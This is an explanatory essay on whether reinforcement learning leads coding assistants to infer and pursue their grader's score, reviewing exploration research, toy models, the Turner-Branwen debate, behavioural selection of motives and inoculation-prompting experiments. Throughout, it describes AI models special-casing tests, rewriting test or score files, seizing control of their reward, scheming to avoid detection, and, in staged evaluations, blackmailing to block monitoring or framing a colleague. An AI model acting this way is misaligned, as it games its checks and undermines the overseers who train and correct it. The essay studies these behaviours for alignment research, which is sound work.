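Finnveden's distinction applies to the coding assistant. Tests with errors and reviewers with particular tastes are small divergences that come up often, and trying to satisfy them endangers no one. Taking over the computer that calculates the score is rare, and developers try to prevent it. Turner's point is therefore a good reason to doubt that training teaches the assistant to tamper with its scoring, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the assistant learns to tailor its code to the tests.

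### Learning what to look for

Even harmless exploration can be hard to learn, because its value depends on skills that the system does not have yet. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot gets no reward for finding ingredients until it can cook with them, and it cannot learn to cook until it can find them. Early in training it does both badly. If it happens to search well but then cooks badly, it learns from the low reward to stop searching, and so loses its chance to practise cooking.

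The configuration file that names the scorer creates the same trap. On tasks with a style guide, an assistant that always works honestly averages 0.71. If it opens the file, which lowers its score by 0.05, and then works honestly whatever the file contains, it averages 0.66, so training discourages it from opening the file. Opening the file raises its average only once it special-cases the tests more than about a fifth of the time when the file names them. But it has to open files to learn to do that.

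Rewards that arrive late make the problem worse. Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez point out in *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) that an agent that infers its task from rewards has nothing to infer from until it has already succeeded. Their simulated robots had to find a hidden location and got no signal before reaching it. The researchers took failed attempts from the agent's memory and rescored them as if the place the robot had reached had been the goal, which gave the agent successes to learn from. The agent learned to adapt using only the late reward, and did about as well as agents trained with a reward for getting closer.

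Liu and colleagues solved their version by giving the agent a label for each training problem. The agent first learned how to act when it knew the problem, keeping only the useful information from the label. It then learned to explore to recover that information without the label. They prove that this leads to optimal behaviour if the networks are flexible enough and there is enough training data. In their tests, it earned 90% higher returns than earlier methods, including VariBAD. The earlier methods could represent the optimal policy but tended to get stuck before reaching it, as Duan and colleagues' network did on the 50-armed bandit. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), many methods add this kind of structure when tasks require complicated exploration, because plain training on the final objective is not enough.

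A coding assistant that infers from the prompt how it will be scored avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't need a reward during the episode or an extensive search.

### How well language agents explore

Language models have been weak at exploring within an episode. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews several studies of models playing bandits, beginning with a 2024 study in which Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that models rarely explored robustly. Later work improved exploration by fine-tuning models or by having them explicitly carry out a classical exploration algorithm.

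Training on tasks does not reliably teach agents to explore. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 steps in simulated environments with no task and asked them to find out as much as they could. They then counted how many facts from a list each agent had discovered, such as which places it could reach and which objects it could use. Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few states. Alternating this training with training that rewarded discoveries made agents explore more widely and do better on tasks. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) gives a likely reason. Developers usually train agents to finish a task in few steps, which gives them little incentive to learn anything else about their surroundings.

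Training can even narrow what a model tries. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on puzzles whose states look unlike ordinary text. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, its success rate on its most likely attempt rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. The researchers call this *exploration collapse*. Two smaller models improved on both measures in Sokoban, but on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid, the eight-attempt rate fell for all four models they trained.

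Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed what training rewards. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. The objective adds up the rewards across attempts:

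$$J=\mathbb E\big[G_1+\gamma\,G_2+\gamma^2 G_3\big]$$

Here $G_k$ is the reward from attempt $k$, with later steps discounted, and $\gamma$ discounts later attempts in the same way. With the default $\gamma=0.6$, success on the second attempt is worth 0.6 as much as success on the first, so gathering information early can be worthwhile even if it lowers the reward from the first attempt.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the games Sokoban and MineSweeper and on Webshop, a simulated online shop. They compared LaMer with three prompting methods and four standard reinforcement learning methods, giving each method the same number of attempts per update. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three. The middle row shows the strongest of the standard methods.

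| | Sokoban (1 / 3 attempts) | MineSweeper (1 / 3 attempts) | Webshop (1 / 3 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, plain prompt | 6.8 / 12.9 | 4.5 / 8.6 | 1.4 / 2.3 |
| Best standard method | 41.6 / 44.1 | 52.0 / 55.1 | 73.4 / 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 / 55.9 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 67.8 / 89.1 |

The standard method gained at most three points from two extra attempts, while LaMer gained between 13 and 30. On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt, which fits an agent that gives up some early success to learn about the task. It did better than the standard method on two kinds of household task outside its training, scoring 81.0% against 58.1% on one and 50.2% against 36.0% on the other. LaMer worked better with only its written reflections in context than when the context also included the full record of earlier attempts. Training took about twice as long because the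 attempts at each task had to run one after another.

These results partly support the Bayes-optimality argument. The standard objective rewards success in a single attempt, so an agent does not fall short of it by learning nothing from a failed attempt. When Jiang and colleagues began rewarding later attempts, the agents learned to use them, so training did move behaviour towards what the score rewarded. The implications for a coding assistant depend on whether its training lets it see a score and try again. The agents were also small, and the largest current models may explore much better.

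### When reasoning about the grader takes over

*Physics of RL*, Meinke's toy model of why varied training might favour reward-seeking, describes a race between two ways of scoring well. Some attempts in environment $i$ include reasoning about the grader, and $p_i$ is their share. These attempts have an average score of $S_i$. The others rely on *local skill*, meaning habits that suit this kind of task, and average $L_i$. The expected score is a mixture of the two:

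$$J_i=p_i\,S_i+(1-p_i)\,L_i$$

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1 and change during training. Let $z$, $x$ and $y$ be the logarithms of the odds of $p$, $S$ and $L$. Following the gradient of the expected score in a single environment gives growth equations of the kind that Meinke describes:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p)(S-L),\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=a_S\,p\,S(1-S),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=a_L(1-p)\,L(1-L)$$

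The equation for $z$ has the same form as Geodesic's rule. Reasoning about the grader becomes more common while it scores better than local skill, but only slowly while it is rare. In the other two equations, each skill improves in proportion to the number of attempts that use it, and the constants $a_S$ and $a_L$ set how quickly each is learned.

Suppose reasoning about the grader scores better than local skill but is rare at first. Nearly every attempt then practises local skill, which keeps improving. If local skill catches up before reasoning about the grader becomes common, that reasoning loses its advantage and stays rare. Reasoning about the grader can become common in a single environment if it starts with a large enough lead, or if it starts with an equal score but improves much faster.

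Training on many environments changes the race because of *transfer*, meaning that practice in one environment also changes behaviour in others. If there are $M$ identical environments and a fraction $c$ of the change from each carries over to every other, the rate of change is multiplied by $1+(M-1)c$. If all three quantities transferred equally well, adding identical environments would speed up the whole race without changing the winner. But if the habit of reasoning about graders transfers and local skills do not, each extra environment speeds up only the habit, so the habit wins above some critical number of environments.

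Suppose that 1 attempt in 1,000 reasons about the grader at the start and that these attempts score 0.6, while local skill starts at 0.2. Suppose also that $a_L=1$, that the habit transfers with $c=0.1$, and, for simplicity, that $S$ stays at 0.6. The critical number is then about 5,400 environments. If only 1 attempt in 10,000 reasons about the grader, it is about 54,000. The critical number would be lower if the skill of reasoning about graders also improved and transferred. In Meinke's own calculations, plotting the critical number against the starting share on logarithmic scales gave roughly a straight line, and the pattern was similar when the environments differed from one another.

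Apart from the two-way split of attempts and the perfect score that both routes can reach, the model rests on several other strong assumptions:

- One number per environment describes how often attempts reason about the grader.
- Practising local skill does not improve attempts that reason about the grader, and the reverse. Meinke calls this probably unrealistic and suggests that reasoning about the grader would win more easily if it could draw on local skill.
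- The effects of different environments add up, and all environments train at the same time.
- Reasoning about the grader costs nothing. One commenter on the post objected that if such reasoning depends on local skill anyway, a system would do better to develop the local skill further than to pay for both.

Another commenter points out that arithmetic also transfers well between environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Meinke notes that his analysis applies equally to other habits that help in enough environments. For a coding assistant, these could include reproducing a bug before fixing it or reading the whole request twice. The model makes it plausible that varied environments favour general strategies, but reasoning about the grader is only one candidate.

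Nobody has validated the model on real training. Meinke thinks refining the mathematics is pointless until experiments confirm some of its features, and that existing training runs are too complicated for testing individual assumptions. He proposes building small test cases. Researchers would fine-tune a language model so that reasoning about the grader gives it an advantage in some environments, train it on single environments and then on several, and measure how far each skill and the habit of reasoning about the grader transfer.

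### Starting from a model that already knows about graders

Supporters of the argument can answer the exploration problem by pointing to pretraining, when a language model first learns from a large body of text. That text includes many discussions of unit tests, code reviews and marking schemes. In the growth equations, this knowledge raises the starting share $p$, and the critical number of environments falls in proportion. It also makes the configuration-file trap easier to escape, because the model knows how to use the file's contents the first time it opens one.

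Chen and colleagues' results fit this reply. In environments that resembled ordinary text, such as Webshop and a simulated household, training raised both the success of the most likely attempt and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts. They partly fixed the problem on unfamiliar puzzles by teaching the model, before reinforcement learning, to describe the current state of the game and predict the next one, using its own earlier play. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved 59.8% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 25.6% after ordinary training. Models seem to explore better in environments they can already describe and predict, and coding projects with tests are among the environments most familiar to language models.

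Knowledge from pretraining can also stop a system from checking what earns reward. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, labeled the arms of a bandit with text that suggested which might give high rewards. The language models explored less and relied on the labels, which helped when the labels matched the rewards and severely hurt performance when they did not. An assistant might similarly see a folder of tests, assume that the tests decide its score, and never discover that a reviewer decides it. It would be acting on a belief about its grader, but a Bayes-optimal policy would have taken into account how often such folders are misleading.

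Pretraining also improves ordinary skills, which in Meinke's race works against reasoning about the grader. If local skill starts at 0.5 instead of 0.2 in the earlier illustration, the critical number rises from about 5,400 to about 123,000. A good programmer gains less from thinking about the tests, because good code passes most of them. The effect of pretraining therefore depends on whether it raises the share of attempts that consider the grader by more than it shrinks the advantage of doing so. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effect of pretraining. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he allowed that training on a broad range of tasks might favour thinking about reward, for much the same reason that Mallen and Shlegeris later gave. He added that such training selects equally strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

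### Scores that require using the cue

A second reply does not depend on training reaching the optimal policy. In the example with tests and a reviewer, a policy that ignores the style guide and every other sign of who the scorer is can average at most 0.80, so any policy that averages more must be using at least one of those signs.

The example also shows how much use a given score implies. Let $g$ be the chance that the assistant works honestly when it sees a style guide, and $n$ the chance when it does not. Its average score is

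$$J=0.80+0.082\,g-0.302\,n$$

A policy that ignores the guide has $g=n$, so it averages $0.80-0.22\,g$, which is at most 0.80. Rearranging the formula shows that $g-n$ must be at least $(J-0.80)/0.082$. An assistant that averages 0.841, halfway between 0.80 and the best possible 0.882, must therefore be at least 50 percentage points more likely to work honestly when it sees the guide. This holds however the assistant was trained and whether or not training has converged.

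The reply works only for scores above the limit for policies that ignore the cue. A policy can score 0.80, which is 91% of the best possible score, without any inference. If honest work passed all the tests, the limit would equal the optimum and no score would be evidence of inference. Nobody knows the limit for real coding tasks. Developers might estimate it by training a copy of the model on tasks with the cues removed or shuffled, then comparing the scores.

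A score above the limit shows only that the assistant's behaviour depends on something correlated with the scorer, not why the assistant responds to the cue. It may be following an if-then rule, recognising projects from training, or using the style guide as a description of how the users want their code written.

### Does competence require a model of the grader?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a broader result of this type in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal and acts in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe and reach. One of their examples is a maintenance robot whose goal is either to repair a machine or to find an engineer. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

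The proof extracts predictions from the agent's choices. If the robot heads for the engineer, its choice reveals that it treats the repair as less likely to succeed. By posing many either-or goals of this kind, the researchers can estimate the probability $P$ that any given action leads from one state to another. The error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with a probability of one half and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.24 when goals have up to 11 sub-goals and 0.075 when they have up to 101. So an agent that handles long sequences of goals well must carry accurate information about how its environment responds, even if nobody built a model of the environment into it. The exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody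 can extract a useful estimate from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

The theorem does not extend directly to hidden scoring rules. Its environment has no reward function, and its agent always knows the goal, whereas the coding assistant has to work out which scoring rule applies. The theorem covers a grader only when the grader is part of the environment the agent acts in. For example, an assistant that could reliably carry out long plans such as "make this test pass, then that one" would need to predict how the test program responds to its changes. The theorem does not cover a reviewer who reads the code after the episode ends, because the reviewer never appears in any state the assistant reaches.

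*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) considers environments that the agent only partly observes, which is closer to the assistant's position. But hidden facts about the environment are different from a hidden goal. An agent could predict exactly what a reviewer would reward, because someone might ask it to please the reviewer, and still ignore the reviewer on every other task.

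## Whether a policy that infers the score also has it as a goal

An assistant can predict what a reviewer would reward without caring whether it gets the reward. The last step of the Bayes-optimality argument needs the caring as well, because it moves from a policy that infers its score to a system that seeks the grader's approval. Three claims are easy to run together here:

- *Fit*: the assistant's behaviour scores well on the training tasks.
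- *Representation*: the assistant has some internal picture of the scoring rule, and its actions depend on that picture.
- *Pursuit*: the assistant picks actions because they score well, and keeps doing so when a good score and a good result come apart, including outside training.

The theorem about the best policy shows only that its behavior fits the training tasks. Mikulik and colleagues found belief-like states in small networks, which is partial evidence that policies trained on simple games represent what they infer. Neither result can settle whether a policy has the score as a goal, because that depends on how it would act when facing choices that training may never have presented.

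Turner defines the pursuit of reward by behaviour in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only if it has an internal representation of the grader, so the same model could be classified differently under the two definitions.

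### A rule that needs no grader

In the example with tests and a reviewer, the rule "work honestly if there is a style guide, otherwise special-case the tests" earns the optimal average of 0.882. The rule doesn't refer to the score or how it is assigned. When there is no style guide, as in 66% of tasks, a system that follows the rule chooses points over a working program, so it looks like one of Turner's reward optimizers. But it would still special-case the tests in those tasks if honest work earned the points instead.

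The rule and true inference lead to different behavior when a new cue appears. Suppose that after training, the assistant meets a project with no style guide but with a note saying that a senior engineer reads and scores every submission. An assistant that follows the rule special-cases and scores 0, while one that takes the note as evidence about its scorer works honestly and scores 0.9. If a project has a style guide and a note saying that only the tests count, the assistant that follows the rule works honestly and scores 0.5, while the one that infers its scorer special-cases and scores 1. No training task contained such notes, so both assistants averaged 0.882 in training.

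The new cue has to be strong to distinguish the two assistants. Without a style guide, the odds of review are 2 to 64, and honest work has the higher expected score only when the odds exceed about 0.56. The cue therefore has to be about 18 times as common on reviewed projects as on tested ones before an ideal reasoner changes its behaviour. With a weaker cue, both assistants special-case, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither infers anything.

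The two differ further when the scorer is new. Suppose the company starts scoring code by how fast it runs, and the project's files include the timing script. Under the rule, the only options are still honest work and special-casing. An assistant that reads the script can write fast code, even though speed earned nothing extra in training. The theorem does not cover scorers that never occur in training, so this ability would probably come from what a language model learned about scripts and speed in pretraining.

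An assistant that adapts to the timing script may not have the score as a goal. It may write fast code because it treats the script as evidence of what the company needs. Testing this requires a case where the assistant has detected that scoring well differs from meeting the company's needs. For example, it may have detected that the script times the program on an empty file. Writing code that is fast only on empty files would then be evidence that it pursues the score. Reporting the flaw, or writing code that is fast on real files but scores lower, would be evidence against this.

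### Reward as a builder of habits

Turner expects agents trained by reinforcement learning to end up caring mainly about things other than reward. He gives the example of a person going out for pizza, who thinks that it will be fun to see friends, that the pizza shop is nearby and that the slice is close enough to bite. The taste releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. It strengthens a thought such as "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" only if the person was having it. Turner grants that someone who often thinks this way may come to care about reward itself, but he sees no reason why most agents would start out thinking this way.

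He then drops the word "reward", which he thinks suggests pleasure, and calls the signal a "cognition-updater". In his example, a human presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, and each press strengthens the routines that led the robot to do so. Later the robot works out that the button changes its own network. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to put away trash. Its training has built it to put away trash, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

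Turner also responds to the argument that training selects for high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not mainly try to maximise the number of their descendants, so selecting for something does not by itself produce agents that aim at it. Selection for reward also selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If the agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward and agents that seek red objects.

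How well this applies to the coding assistant depends on what its reward correlates with. In the two-scorer example, honest work does not earn the higher score on 80 of 100 tasks, so training does not select for "do the task well". The score there always tracks something closer to the grader, which is passing the tests or satisfying the reviewer, depending on who is scoring. Turner's argument is strongest when graders reward what their designers wanted, and it weakens as grading errors become more common and more varied. Even when such errors are common and varied, the assistant may have learned a set of habits for particular kinds of test, with no thought of being graded.

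One of his replies depends on the agent starting out with no knowledge. Asked why an early agent would not think "putting trash away will lead to reward", he asks why a robot in a blue room would not think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue". A robot that starts out knowing nothing has no more reason to think of reward than of the wall. A language model already knows about graders from pretraining, so its thoughts before a high score are much more likely to include thoughts about the grader.

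His claim is also narrower than its slogan. He expects intelligent agents to have secondary, weaker values around reward, since many people seem to have them. A later note limits the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which build no model of the environment.

### Swapping the arms of a bandit

Branwen replied that the claim fails even under that restriction, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that contains its own learning procedure. He illustrated this with two networks trained by the same simple policy-gradient algorithm to choose between two arms.

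One network has no memory and receives no input. The left arm gives the reward, so training strengthens the habit of pulling left. If someone then swaps the arms, the network keeps pulling left. Further training has to undo that habit before it can build the opposite one, and this slow process repeats after every swap. Turner's account describes this network well.

The other network is recurrent and receives the history of its rewards. After a swap, it pulls the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, gets no reward, and abruptly switches arms, although its weights have not changed. This requires swaps to have occurred in training, as they did in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments. Branwen describes the network as having learned to update a probability that a swap has occurred and to switch arms once doing so maximises its reward. The training algorithm does not model swaps, but he says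 it has produced a system for which reward is the target.

A short calculation shows where a number like five could come from. Suppose the good arm pays 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%. Each pull without a payout is then four times as likely if the arms have swapped, so it multiplies the odds of a swap by four. If the odds start at 1 to 500, four failures raise them to about 0.5 and a fifth raises them to about 2. At that point the other arm is the better bet. (This ignores the small chance that the swap happened partway through the run of failures.)

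However, a counter that changes arms after five failures in a row makes the same choice without computing probabilities or representing a swap. Branwen similarly notes that planning takes a lot of computation, so once the recurrent network has found a good strategy, developers could replace the network with a one-line rule that repeats the last action if recent rewards are high and otherwise switches. He takes this to show that the boundary between habit and planning is blurred. It also means that quick adaptation to a changed reward cannot establish that a policy has the score as a goal, since this rule adapts without having any goal.

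A bandit is also a poor test case for Turner's definition, because its only task is to collect payouts, so nobody can offer the network reward without the task or the task without reward. The meaning of "reward" also becomes ambiguous once the weights are frozen. The reward number no longer changes the weights, so it is no longer a cognition-updater in Turner's sense. But the recurrent network still receives the number as an input and acts on it, and it would act on a false number just as readily.

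Branwen adds that a network could do better still if its input indicated which arm gives the reward. It would then switch arms without first getting a bad result. This version is the closest to the coding assistant, which also works from cues. His reply therefore shows that a training algorithm without goals can produce a system that tracks reward. His example doesn't address whether such a system also prefers a high score to a finished task.

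Branwen appeals to evolution too, noting that it has no goals or plans but produced people who plan to win at Go. This is compatible with Turner's point about genetic fitness. Together they suggest that training can produce systems that plan towards goals, and that those goals may differ from what training selected for.

### Motives that earn the same score

The behavioural selection model of Mallen and Shlegeris describes this difficulty in general terms, as a question of which motives cause their own survival. A motive leads to actions, the actions lead to a score, the score leads to reinforcement, and reinforcement gives the motive influence over the deployed system. Different motives aim at different links in this chain.

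A policy with a mixture of narrow drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, aims at things that come before the score, such as making visible tests pass. A grader-seeker aims at the score itself, and a schemer aims at something that comes after deployment. If all three perform perfectly in training, they take the same actions and receive the same reinforcement.

The table gives idealised predictions for four assistants that would all average 0.882 in the two-scorer example. The assistant in the last row sees itself as helpful, but training has convinced it that users want whatever scores well, a possibility that Redwood Research mentions.

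| Motive | No style guide, but a note names a reviewer | Only the tests count, but the user insists on general code | A credible offer of top marks for deleting the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the if-then rule | Special-cases | Special-cases | The rule does not cover it |
| Seeking the score | Works honestly | Special-cases | Deletes it |
| Scheming | Works honestly | Special-cases | Declines, to avoid detection |
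| Helping users, who supposedly want high scores | Works honestly | Works honestly, if the user convinces it | Probably declines |

No column of the table appeared in training, so training scores cannot show which row describes a given assistant. Redwood Research says that other properties of the motives, such as simplicity, decide among those that score equally well. It calls these properties "implicit priors". Seeking the score is a single goal that applies to every task, so training reinforces it on all of them. Scheming is also a single goal, but it requires the further reasoning that a high score is worth having only as a means to something later. Training never rewards that reasoning separately, so it may fade and leave a system that seeks the score for its own sake.

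This argument describes only a tendency, and it can also favour the kludge. With two graders and one informative cue, the kludge is a single if-then rule, and it's hard to think of anything simpler. As the number of different graders grows, the kludge needs more and more rules, while "find out what scores well and do that" stays the same length. The argument for grader-seeking therefore depends on how many kinds of grader a company uses. It also assumes that training ends with motives that score close to the maximum, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that score-seeking motives will arise.

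"Seeking the score" is itself a family of goals. Redwood Research distinguishes reward on the episode, return on a single action, and influence in deployment. The *return* on an action at step $t$ adds up the rewards that follow it, usually giving later ones less weight:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is common for language models, raising the return on each action also raises the reward on the episode, so training results can't distinguish a system that pursues one from a system that pursues the other. The two goals can lead to different actions when developers score each step separately, because a step chosen for its own return may lower the score of another step. A system that wants influence in deployment would act differently from both if it expected a high score to get it withdrawn. The Bayes-optimality argument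 concerns the expected score on the current episode, so it gives no reason to favor one of these goals over another when they lead to the same actions.

### When nobody is grading

The theorem doesn't determine how a system behaves outside its training tasks. Ungraded work for real users falls outside them unless the company also trains on it. For a system that pursues the score, it's also unclear what the score would be when nobody computes one.

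Redwood Research calls this question ambiguous and suggests that much depends on whether the system conditions on being in training. A system that does so acts as though it will be scored, however strong the evidence that it won't be, while one that doesn't gives less weight to getting a high score as it becomes more confident that it won't be scored.

This difference does not show in the behavior of a purely score-seeking assistant. Let $q$ be the probability it assigns to being scored. The expected score of each action is $q$ times the score that action would get in training, so the ranking of the actions is the same whether $q$ is 0.9 or 0.001. The assistant becomes indifferent between actions only when $q$ is exactly zero.

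The two kinds of assistant can behave differently once they have another motive. Suppose an assistant is sure that if anything scores the task, the tests will, and that it also cares slightly about users, which adds 0.1 to the value of honest work. If it conditions on being in training, special-casing is worth 1 and honest work 0.6, so it always special-cases. If it doesn't, special-casing is worth $q$ and honest work $0.5q+0.1$, so it works honestly whenever $q$ is below 0.2. The concern for users therefore changes only the second assistant's behavior, and does so for most real customers.

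Training may favour conditioning, because an assistant that does not condition loses points whenever it mistakes a training task for real use and acts on its other motives. But this pressure exists only if the assistant sometimes makes that mistake. If $q$ never falls below 0.2 during training, both assistants special-case every such task and earn identical scores. Their behaviour then differs only after deployment, when the assistant becomes more confident that it is unobserved than it ever was in training.

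Other motives are not necessarily benign. Redwood Research says that a small desire for long-term power could surface in the same circumstances. It also doubts that an advanced system would keep goals like "maximise the current reward" after much reflection, since the idea of reward applies poorly to many situations the system might face.

### The intended task and the number on the screen

The examples so far have treated the score as a judgment of the code, but it is also a physical record, usually a number stored on a computer. An assistant could aim to do what the user wants, to pass the tests, or to make the stored number high. Code that special-cases the tests passes them without doing what the user wants. Editing the file that holds the score produces a high number without doing either.

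Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is the clearest example of an agent that aims at the score. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more initial weight, updates those weights by Bayes' rule and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It is Bayes-optimal for its starting beliefs, but nobody could run it because it would need unlimited computation.

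Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, explain why such an agent cannot be trusted to do arbitrary tasks. Using reward to direct an agent works only if solving the task yields more reward than anything else the agent could do. That holds while the agent is weak. Once it can take control of its reward, it can give itself the maximum for the rest of its existence, and people who might interfere become a threat. Cohen and colleagues call this *reward hijacking* and describe it as the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser.

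Suppose an operator reads the agent's work and types a number from 0 to 1 as its reward. The agent considers two hypotheses, that reward depends on the quality of the work and that reward is whatever number someone types. Both fit every past episode equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. Honest work earns 0.9 per episode under either hypothesis, while seizing the keyboard earns 1 if reward is the typed number and 0 if it depends on quality.

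If only the present episode matters, seizing the keyboard is worthwhile when the agent gives the typed-number hypothesis a probability above 0.9. If many episodes remain and a failed attempt loses only one episode's reward, a much smaller probability is enough, because a successful attempt also benefits the agent in every later episode. At a probability of 0.5 the attempt is worthwhile with more than 9 episodes left, and at 0.1 with more than 81. The typed-number hypothesis is also true, so an agent will find it more likely as it learns more about the room.

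Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that avoids this. It maximises reward only within the current episode, and it runs in a sealed room with an operator. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, and its rewards are settled by then. The agent therefore can't raise its score by affecting the outside world, so it has no use for power there, even if it knows exactly how to get it. The design is strongly idealised. The agent's hypotheses must include the true description of the world, which makes it impossible to run, like AIXI. Coding assistants also often have network access during the episode, which the sealed room rules out.

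Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward but thinks this is irrelevant in practice, because he knows of no real training method whose limit is AIXI. The disagreement is about how an agent comes to consider an action. AIXI evaluates every possible action, including those it has never tried. Policy-gradient training reinforces only actions that the system has taken, as Turner pointed out about convergence theorems. A network that had learned to plan could still consider seizing its reward without having done so before, and Branwen argues that training can produce such networks.

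The Bayes-optimality argument covers special-casing tests, which training tasks give the assistant a chance to do, but not editing a score file that it could never reach in training. Predicting reward hijacking also requires assuming that the assistant has generalised from passing tests to having the score itself as a goal.

### Rewarding the same cheat under a different prompt

If the score determined which goals a system learns, two systems rewarded for the same behaviour should behave alike in other situations. *Inoculation prompting* tests this. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. The system still cheats during training, but the cheating now complies with the prompt.

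Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment they trained a small language model, Qwen 2 with 7 billion parameters, on programming solutions that all passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Some models saw the ordinary task description, while others also saw one of four instructions asking for code that passes only that test. When tested without the instruction, the models trained with it hard-coded less and solved more problems than those trained without it. With two of the four instructions, they also solved more problems than the original model, although every solution they were trained on cheated. Four unrelated instructions, such as one about using lowercase letters, worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts does not by itself explain the effect.

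Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction used in training tended to protect better against a bad behaviour the more strongly it elicited that behaviour from the model before training. The correlation was 0.57 for test-cheating in one model, 0.57 for flattering agreement with users, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. This fits the explanation that when the instruction already leads the model to cheat, training does less to change how the model behaves without it. Small changes in wording can matter, though. Telling a model to *behave* as if the user's answer is correct reduced flattery, but telling it to *respond* as if the answer is correct worked much less well.

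Those models learned by imitation, while the Bayes-optimality argument is about reinforcement learning. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learn to cheat in its own coding environments can become misaligned much more broadly, and that telling them the cheating is acceptable largely prevents this. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest code failed. The prompt included hints that the model could cheat by hard-coding the expected answers or by exiting the program before any test could run. There were five training runs for each condition.

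They then measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse. The other two came from staged situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

The ordinary and the inoculated models both learned to cheat, and those that did ended up cheating about 100% of the time. The ordinary cheaters had average misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run, while the inoculated ones scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. So a permissive sentence in the prompt made policies that did the same rewarded thing in training behave differently elsewhere. However, a team at the UK AI Security Institute, using other models and environments,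 measured no benefit from inoculation.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the permissive view in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view under challenge, and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt, it was more misaligned than the ordinary cheaters, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. This suggests that a model's stated view of a behaviour is a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it, which is also a reason to be cautious about relying on a model's answer when asked whether it wants a high score.

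*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows a drawback of inoculation in a simpler environment, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by rewriting the test file. When trained without safeguards, one model with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating in 96% of cases. When trained with inoculation, it hardly cheated once the instruction was removed, but its ability to solve the puzzle honestly fell early in training and only partly recovered. A penalty for detected cheating preserved that ability better.

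### What inoculated models learn instead

These experiments show that fit does not determine what a system carries into new situations, but they are weaker evidence about grader-seeking. Blackmailing a company or framing a colleague would not obviously please anyone who scores code, so the ordinary cheaters seem to have learned something more like "I am an assistant that does bad things" than "I want a high score". That is closer to Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever thoughts accompanied the behaviour, than to the account in which training instils the score as a goal. The comparison is also imperfect because the two groups learned the same action in response to different prompts, and the permissive sentence changes the model's information about what the user wants.

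Inoculated models may also have learned a rule about their prompts rather than one about cheating. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Earlier work had shown that training on the same code without this request makes models broadly misaligned. The model trained with the request seemed fine on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the researchers made the questions resemble the teaching requests. GPT-4o, trained in the same way, hardly ever did so.

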